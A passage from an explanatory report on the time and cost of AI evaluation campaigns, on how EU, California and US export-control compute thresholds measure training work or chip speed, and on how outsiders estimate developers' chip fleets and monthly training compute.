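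*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports a similar loss on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The paper's analysis excluded about 27% of runs because of infrastructure errors. If 30% of the attempts in the worked example failed this way, and each failure took as long as a successful attempt, the campaign would take nine and a half days.

Testers can repeat an attempt that crashes, but a slow one is harder to judge. An agent with a three-hour limit can write 378,000 tokens at 35 tokens a second and twice as many at 70, so the same model can look less capable when a busy service slows it down. *Accelerate Bench* counts running out of time as the agent's failure. In *Benchmarks as Software*, the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they gave wrong answers. Of the timed-out attempts that had a grade, 11.8% passed because the agent had already done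 enough.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the configuration of the test machines could change scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried six configurations and that scores differed by six points between the most and least generous. Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented needless failures. Resources beyond that helped agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't.

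Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. At Reflection AI, subtle bugs in the software that isolated test environments affected some important outside benchmarks, so the company moved those tasks to small virtual machines, which behave more like ordinary Linux computers.

Some evaluation tasks are faulty. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. On the tasks that changed, 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts had gone into work that the corrected version accepts as solvable. A developer can avoid such waste in the main campaign by first testing the tasks on a small scale.

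### What real campaigns took and cost

Several research projects from 2026 had the same structure as a large evaluation, with many agents working at once.

| Project | Time the agents worked | Reported size or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search for enzymes | 21 hours | About 950 agents and 210 million tokens |
| Anthropic's attack on HAWK | About 60 hours | About $100,000 |
| Anthropic's attack on a weakened AES | About a week | 1 billion output tokens, about $100,000 |
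| OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem | About 88 hours | Thousands of agents |

In Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), Claude searched DNA data with only high-level direction from scientists. Its agents examined more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. An expert would have needed weeks or months for this, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* gives the number of tokens and the figures for OpenAI's project. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the discovery has since become controversial.

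The search averaged only 2,800 output tokens a second, or about three per agent. At 35 tokens a second, each agent could have written its share in under two hours. Either the agents spent most of the 21 hours running programs and waiting for results, or far fewer than 950 were active at a time. In both cases, more chips for running Claude would have done little to speed up the search.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard meant to prevent forgery by quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Several agents worked together. One dismissed the key idea too early, but another pursued it. They exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. In a project like this, extra agents can explore more ideas at once,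 but they can't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Claude took about a week to find and refine it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it from start to finish. Doubling Claude's speed would have cut the AES project from about five weeks to four and a half.

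Costs per attempt are usually much smaller. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, tested models on hacking tasks with unusually high limits on each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's attempts, with up to 1,000 steps each, cost from under $1 to nearly $100. At $10 an attempt, the worked example would cost $40,000. At the AES project's rate of $100 per million output tokens, it would cost $400,000.

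*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly agents use a computer, couldn't cover every combination of model, software and settings because of the cost. Its smaller sets of representative tasks give about the same scores as the full benchmarks. Its published times exclude environment setup and grading, so a campaign would take longer.

### How token limits affect measured ability

A low token limit makes a campaign faster and cheaper, but the model may fail tasks it could have solved with a higher limit. AISI's limits count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. If it read 14 tokens for each one it wrote, a 50-million-token attempt would include about 3.3 million written tokens and take 26 hours at a writing speed of 35 tokens a second.

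In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much higher token limits than usual. Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks ten times, for a total of 23,880 attempts. These would have used 329 billion tokens if every attempt had reached its limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain |
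|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 tasks. The small gains on the software benchmarks partly reflect their high usual token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%, so most of the benefit came before the usual limit. HealthBench gained almost nothing even though its usual limit was very low.

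Hacking tasks benefit more from higher token limits. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each equal gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off.

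Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models could complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million increased that length to about 14 hours. Newer models also gain more from high limits, so a fixed limit makes progress look slower than it is.

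For the longest tasks, the time a single attempt takes becomes the main limit on how quickly a campaign can finish. An attempt that uses a billion tokens, with 14 read for each one written, would take 22 days if the model writes 35 tokens a second. A developer can shorten the attempt by generating tokens faster or by splitting the task among several agents, but not by adding machines to run separate attempts.

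Splitting a token budget across several shorter attempts is quicker than using it all on one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting worked best on benchmarks where the model only has to answer a question, and worst where it has to build on its earlier work in an environment. Burst capacity is therefore most useful for short, independent questions.

Testers can get the scores at every lower token limit from one set of long attempts, without running a separate campaign for each, as long as the agent doesn't pace itself according to the limit. For example, if an agent first solves a task after 8 million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure at a limit of 5 million and a success at 10 million.

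AISI and Irregular also calculate the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the token limit rises, then climbs once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a good choice for a developer that wants results cheaply. A tester looking for dangerous abilities has to set a higher limit, because an attacker may be willing to pay more for a rare success.

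### Outside testers and developers

Outside testers usually reach a model through the developer's service, so they can't choose how fast it runs. A tester limited to 100,000 output tokens a minute would need 28 days to generate the 4 billion tokens in the worked example, no matter how many test environments it had. The developer could run the same campaign on its own rack, raise the limits, and give each attempt a faster connection to the model.

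Developers also pay less than their customers for the same computing. Anthropic averages almost $7 in revenue per dollar of serving costs. At that ratio, the $100,000 attack on HAWK would have used about $15,000 worth of computing, though the markup on a particular model may be quite different.

Testing an unreleased model takes extra preparation. METR has to set up access controls and fix problems with how the new service behaves. To run its private tasks on an open model, it needs the company hosting the model to agree not to keep the data. METR's capacity is limited, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

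The model may also change before the testing ends. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. An outside tester that needed two weeks to test the first version would have had to start again with the second to discover this.

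## Do legal compute thresholds count speed or work done?

Several governments use computing as a rough sign of how capable an AI model may be. The EU and California count the total operations that go into training a model, a measure of work. US export controls use a chip's rated speed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used total operations for models and rated speed for clusters.

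| Rule | Threshold | What it measures | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Training work | In use as a guideline |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training work | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Training work | In force |
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training work | Revoked |
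| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations a second | Peak speed | Revoked |
| US export controls on chips | A score of 4,800, among other tests | Peak speed, adjusted for number format | Set in 2023, amended since |

### The thresholds on training work

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and protect it from theft. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The EU amended the act in July 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

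California's law took effect in January 2026. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed the computing threshold by October 2025.

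New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced models. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Bills in Congress would add federal requirements, but none had become law by late November.

### How the EU counts training work

The AI Act doesn't explain how to calculate the total, so the European Commission (2025) described two methods in its guidelines for developers. The hardware-based method uses the formula

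C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is average utilization. This is the usual product of chips, time, speed and utilization, with goodput folded into U if L includes stoppages. When the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 25 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilization. The total is 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. Borrowing another 5,000 chips for ten of those days adds 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The total rises only because the developer uses the extra chips to train for more steps. If it used them to finish the same training sooner, the total would stay at about 8.6 × 10²⁴.

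The other method counts the operations directly, so it needs no utilization figure. For many language models, it uses the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

As a general rule, the developer should include all computing that contributes to the model's abilities.

| Counts toward the total | Doesn't have to count |
|---|---|
| All computing that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and other tests |
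| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model whose behavior the new one learns to imitate |
| | Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |
| | Training separate models that score the main model's answers |
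| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computing for all 100. By the same logic, rollouts in reinforcement learning should count, since the model learns from them. The list doesn't mention training steps lost in a crash, but they probably don't count, because nothing in the final model comes from them.

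All operations count equally, whatever the number format. Training the same model on the same data therefore takes about as many FLOP in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, although the 8-bit run may finish sooner.

### Why utilization can decide the result

The estimate has to be accurate to within 30% of the figure the developer reports. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the actual compute could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model reported as under the threshold may have passed it.

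The European Commission assumes 50% utilization in its worked examples. If the true figure is 35%, the estimate is just within the permitted error. For Beam's pretraining, the same assumption would give 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold and far outside the permitted error. The run performed only about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold.

The compute used in Beam's later reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. About 10,500 GPUs running for four weeks could perform 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their 16-bit peak. Together with pretraining, this stage would take Beam past 10²⁵ FLOP if the GPUs averaged more than about 11% of that peak. Their average could have been lower, because most of them were generating rollouts. Without a record of the tokens processed or the utilization, an outsider can't tell whether Beam passed the threshold.

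Developers are supposed to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If they expect it to pass 10²⁵, they have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it. The early estimate matters because a large cluster can pass the threshold in a few days. If the two weeks started only then, a developer could finish a short run before it had to tell anyone.

### The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110

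The revoked order required companies to report large computing clusters as well as large models. Under the definition Data Center Dynamics quotes, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a "theoretical maximum" of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. That maximum is peak capacity, so a company would have had to report even an idle cluster.

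The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold on training work is

time = threshold / (rated speed × share of that speed delivered as useful work).

At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 10²⁶ FLOP takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real runs take longer.

| Useful share of peak | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 days | 11.6 days |
| 35% | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| 14%, as in Beam's pretraining | 8.3 days | 83 days |

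A cluster below the speed threshold could also exceed the work threshold by running long enough. At 35% of peak, a cluster rated at 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 90 days. Beam's cluster, rated at 1.38 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, would need about 600 days at 14% of peak.

Data Center Dynamics pointed out that it was unclear which number format companies should use to measure the cluster's speed. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second would take 40,000 of AMD's MI355X chips in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 20,000 in 8-bit and 10,000 in 4-bit.

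### How export controls score a chip

US export controls avoid most of this ambiguity by adjusting for the number format. Under the Commerce Department's October 2023 rule, a chip's "total processing performance" is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The chip's score is the highest result across formats. The calculation excludes the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for matrices with many zeros.

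The MI355X scores 40,000 whether its speed is measured in 16-bit arithmetic (2,500 × 16), 8-bit (5,000 × 8) or 4-bit (10,000 × 4). Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. The rule required a license to export a chip to China and some other countries if the chip scored 4,800 or more. It also covered some lower-scoring chips with high enough performance per square millimeter, which made it harder to get around the rule by using many small chips.

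The score does not account for memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a score of about 2,400, roughly 15% of the H100's, but gave it 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with the H100's 3.35. The H20 is therefore much better at generating text than its score suggests. In January 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule for some sales to China that allows case-by-case approval for chips with both a score under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6.5 terabytes a second.

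### The case for counting speed

A regulator can check rated speed before a run begins, using only the number of chips and their specifications. Neither depends on how well the developer's software works. Governments have little alternative to rated speed for export controls, because they have to decide on a sale before the buyer has used the chip.

The main objection to using rated speed is that it measures only a cluster's capacity, while the risk comes from how developers use that capacity. A cluster that serves customers all year can have the same rating as one that trains a new model every month. The order's definition also covered only machines in a single data center, but Google has trained a model across more than one.

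A supporter could reply that a cluster report gives early warning, even if it doesn't reveal what the machines are doing. Officials can use it to identify which companies could complete a large run within weeks, then ask those companies for their training plans. Executive Order 14110 paired the cluster threshold with one for models, so it didn't rely on speed alone. A regulator could deal with split clusters by adding up all the machines a company can use for one run.

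### The case for counting work

Total training work is more closely related to the finished model than speed is. It combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which the European Commission calls an imperfect proxy for ability but the most suitable one at present. It also treats fast and slow training alike, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by doubling its chips for a month to finish early or by training for a year on a small cluster.

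A regulator can't measure total work by inspecting a data center. It needs records of how long the chips ran and how much computation they did, and the developer keeps those records. *Training compute thresholds*, a study of the EU rules, discusses the difficulty of verifying such figures and the need for standard methods, according to its abstract. California's law has no systematic check on compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

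The best reply is that a regulator can compare two estimates based on different records. For Beam's pretraining, the hardware method and the count from parameters and tokens differ by about 8%. A developer hiding a much larger run would have to falsify both sets of records consistently. The comparison is weaker for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because the six-FLOP rule doesn't include the text a model generates during training or to produce the data. The Commission can demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

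### Where to set the line

David Sacks, who formerly advised the Trump administration on AI, raised a different objection on November 30, 2026, to a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He said it could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. He also said the leading models were at about 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

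A developer near that line would still need a sizable budget. At 35% of peak, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3.5 million hours on Nvidia's B200, or about $34 million at late November's price of $9.52 an hour. The largest laboratories spend far more than that, but most startups couldn't afford it. California's revenue test is one way to spare smaller companies without raising the computing threshold, though it also exempts a small company that trains a very capable model.

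Raising the threshold also has a drawback, because better training methods let developers get more from each operation. If methods improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would be as good as one trained with about 14 times as much in July 2024, when the EU published its act. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold without a new act of Parliament. According to a California Assembly analysis, a state department there makes annual recommendations, but only the Legislature can change the state's threshold.

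### A proposed limit on how developers divide their computing

In November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended a different kind of rule. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes quarterly reports on how each company divides its computing, and a state power to cap the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The Legislature, which returns on December 7, would have to pass a law before these measures could take effect.

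A cap on a share of computing needs a time window, just as a capacity figure does. Suppose the state capped automated research at 20% of a company's computing, averaged over a 13-week quarter. A company could give it 60% for two weeks and 10% for the other 11. The average would be under 18%, so the company would comply despite spending two weeks at three times the limit. A weekly average would show the burst, but the company would have to keep much more detailed records.

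## How can an outsider estimate what a developer can run in a month?

AI developers rarely publish how many chips they use, so outsiders have to infer the number from electrical power, spending and chip sales. Estimating how much computing those chips can do in a month also requires assumptions about how the developer divides them among different uses and how well they run. On reasonable assumptions, one large training run at OpenAI could have received about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at the end of 2025, or about 5.4 × 10²⁶ if it had used all the company's research machines.

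### From electrical power to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating the chip fleets of five leading developers. Its unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 reaches 1,979 × 10¹² operations a second in that format, and a chip with twice that speed counts as 2 H100e.

OpenAI is the easiest developer to estimate because it disclosed its year-end electrical capacity, which grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure in four steps.

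1. It adjusts the 1.9 GW for rounding, for possible errors in OpenAI's own total, and for a small chance that the figure includes cooling. The median result is 1,950 MW of IT power.
2. It works out which chips draw that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips for several years at a time, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling about three months earlier.
3. It divides the power by the needs of each chip. An H100 with its share of the server takes 1,275 watts and a GB200 takes 1,833. Other computing equipment adds about 14%, for totals of about 1,450 and 2,090 watts.
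4. It converts the chips to H100e. A GB200 counts as 2.53.

A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s with the computing power of 1,210 H100s. An estimate that ignores the chip mix could be off by three-quarters. Epoch AI's mix for the end of 2025 has about three chips from the H100's generation for every two newer Blackwell chips, which gives 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.84 million H100e for 1,950 MW. The full model also includes the older, less efficient A100, and its median is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

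The sales mix is an estimate too. Epoch AI derives it from Nvidia's revenue and chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025.

An outsider can check the estimate from power against spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If its spending rose smoothly, it reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 1.64 million H100e, only 6% below the estimate from power. This implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, while the spending method requires guessing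 both the price and how spending changed during the year.

### Estimates for five developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
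| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centers |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is uncertain because the ranges of their estimates overlap so much. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI assumes that 69% were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. Those two guesses account for most of the uncertainty.

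Meta's figure has the same weakness. Its advertising and recommendation systems also need a lot of AI computing, and the company doesn't publish how it divides its chips between those systems and its AI lab. Epoch AI estimates that the lab's share is between 33% and 80%.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. As a rival, OpenAI had a reason to understate that capacity, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It also assumes that about half the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. This assumption affects the estimate less than the power figure does, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

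Other evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It reportedly spent 42% as much on computing as OpenAI in 2025, although according to the memo it had about three-quarters as much power. Its chips may have been cheaper, or many may have arrived late in the year. But one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, and another in Mississippi probably held 200,000 more. With the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rented elsewhere, a total above a million H100e is plausible.

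The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain because nearly all of its chips were at two sites near Memphis. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 H100e because it assumes a one-in-three chance that part of an expansion was already running.

### What counts as the developer's capacity

Power figures can refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole building. Epoch AI thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 GW is the total for the buildings. In that case, the equipment would draw 1.1 to 1.7 GW, and the fleet would be roughly 1.0 to 1.5 million H100e.

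Chips also take time to start working after a sale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running. The higher figure assumes a three-month delay and the lower one a six-month delay. The cloud company CoreWeave once took about three months to install its hardware, and later cut this to weeks. Early in 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months. These delays matter most for estimates of Google's and Meta's capacity, which start from chip purchases. They affect only the chip mix in OpenAI's estimate, because its power figure should already describe working machines.

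Announced capacity can be much larger than what a developer can run in a month. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported that OpenAI had reached 10 GW of US capacity years early. OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days, so the announcement doesn't show how much it could run the next month.

The hardest machines to classify are those that run a developer's models but belong to a partner's service. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, using computing capacity that may equal up to 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total. It includes the equivalent machines in Anthropic's total, where they make up about 10%, because Anthropic pays for them. The developers may not be able to move these machines to research, so a fairer comparison of surge capacity excludes them from both totals, leaving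 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and about 1.07 million for Anthropic.

Epoch AI counts chips as "used" if they are available to the developer, even if some are idle. Its estimates therefore describe the size of a fleet, and an outsider has to calculate separately how much work the fleet does.

### A month of training on OpenAI's fleet

An H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 0.989 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, half its 8-bit peak. There are 2.592 million seconds in 30 days, so the rated total for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is

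1.74 × 10⁶ × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

No training run could get that much computing capacity. The next step is to estimate how much of the fleet does research, how much of that goes to one run, and how efficiently the chips work.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 1.74 million H100e | Epoch AI's median for December 2025 |
| Number format | 16-bit | Common in training |
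| Length | 30 days | Chosen for the example |
| Research share of the fleet | 50% | OpenAI's approximate split for 2025 |
| MFU | 30% | Assumed; Beam's pretraining averaged 18% |
| One run's share of research | 20% | Assumed |
| Goodput | 90%, or 80% in a surge | Assumed |

With these values, one run gets

4.5 × 10²⁷ × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the run takes all the research capacity and goodput falls to 80%, it gets

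4.5 × 10²⁷ × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The surge uses five times as many chips but does only about 4.4 times as much work, because it wastes a larger share of their capacity. It also stops all experiments and other training runs for a month. If OpenAI could spare the extra chips for only one week of the 30 days, the run would get about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.8 times the normal amount.

Even 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is probably too high for a single run. Such a run would need 870,000 H100e, nearly twice as many as Amazon's Indiana campus held for Anthropic at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents its chips from several cloud companies, so the run would have to span several sites, and very large batches would waste some of the data. The figure is more realistic as the combined total of several runs. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At its normal monthly rate,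 OpenAI would have needed a little over four months to match that.

The assumption that one run gets a fifth of research capacity is plausible for a month in which a large run is under way, even though developers do many other things with their research machines. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. These figures are annual, and a run's share can be higher while it is under way. In a fleet of constant size, a run that took 20% of research capacity for six months would use 10% of the year's total.

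Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Changed assumption | Range tried | Work for one run in 30 days (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 1.25–2.19 million H100e | 0.9–1.5 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 1.2–2.4 |
| Length | 21–42 days | 0.8–1.7 |
| Research share | 40–66% | 1.0–1.6 |
| MFU | 15–35% | 0.6–1.4 |
| One run's share of research | 10–50% | 0.6–3.0 |
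| Goodput | 77–95% | 1.0–1.3 |

The 66% research share comes from Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, and the goodput range comes from Beam and Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Denain and Wu use the same MFU range for pretraining on Nvidia's H800, which has slower links than the H100. The 8-bit result assumes that MFU would stay at 30% even though the peak is twice as high, which is unlikely.

Reinforcement learning would lower the result further. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 5% to 20% for it in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, a month of reinforcement learning on the same chips would perform 0.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

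Setting the fleet, research share, MFU, run share and goodput all to their lowest values gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and setting them all to their highest gives 6.1 × 10²⁶. This 40-fold range is too wide, because some errors would normally cancel. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes Epoch AI's model, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and reports the middle 90% of the results. If each of the five ranges has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the inputs are independent, and equal percentage errors in either direction are about equally likely, the estimate for one run is about 0.35 to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still a sevenfold range. Knowing what share of research machines the run had would narrow this range much more than better information about chips, which would narrow it only slightly.

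### Updating the fleet for growth

The figure for OpenAI's fleet is from the end of 2025, so it is almost a year out of date. According to Epoch AI, the company's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate a fleet grows about 12% a month, which makes little difference during a 30-day campaign but a large one over a year.

Growth in chip sales gives a cautious starting point. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That rate covers only new chips, so an estimate of growth in the total must also include existing ones. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, so about 13 million of those were new. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they will add about 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, or 2.7 times the 2025 figure.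 A developer that kept its share of the world's chips would grow by the same factor, which would give OpenAI about 4.7 million H100e by the end of 2026.

The trend could change. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they weren't statistically significant. Its data didn't yet include sales of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. A single supplier can also grow much faster than the market for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

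OpenAI's spending suggests that it has grown faster than the market. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If OpenAI paid the same price per H100e-hour, its fleet would reach about 5.3 million H100e. The estimate falls to 4.4 million if the price is 20% higher and rises to 6.7 million if it is 20% lower.

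Estimating from power capacity leads to a similar figure. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If all the new power went to GB300 chips, OpenAI's fleet would total 5.3 to 6.4 million H100e.

Together, these methods suggest about 4.5 to 6.5 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2026. With the other assumptions unchanged, one run would get 3.1 to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, and a surge that used all research machines would get 1.4 to 2.0 × 10²⁷. The true figures could be lower if research's share of the fleet has fallen, or higher if it has risen.

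Spending is a less reliable guide to capacity when a developer buys computing at short notice. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's computing bill was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic had bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so its bill has probably grown faster than its computing capacity.

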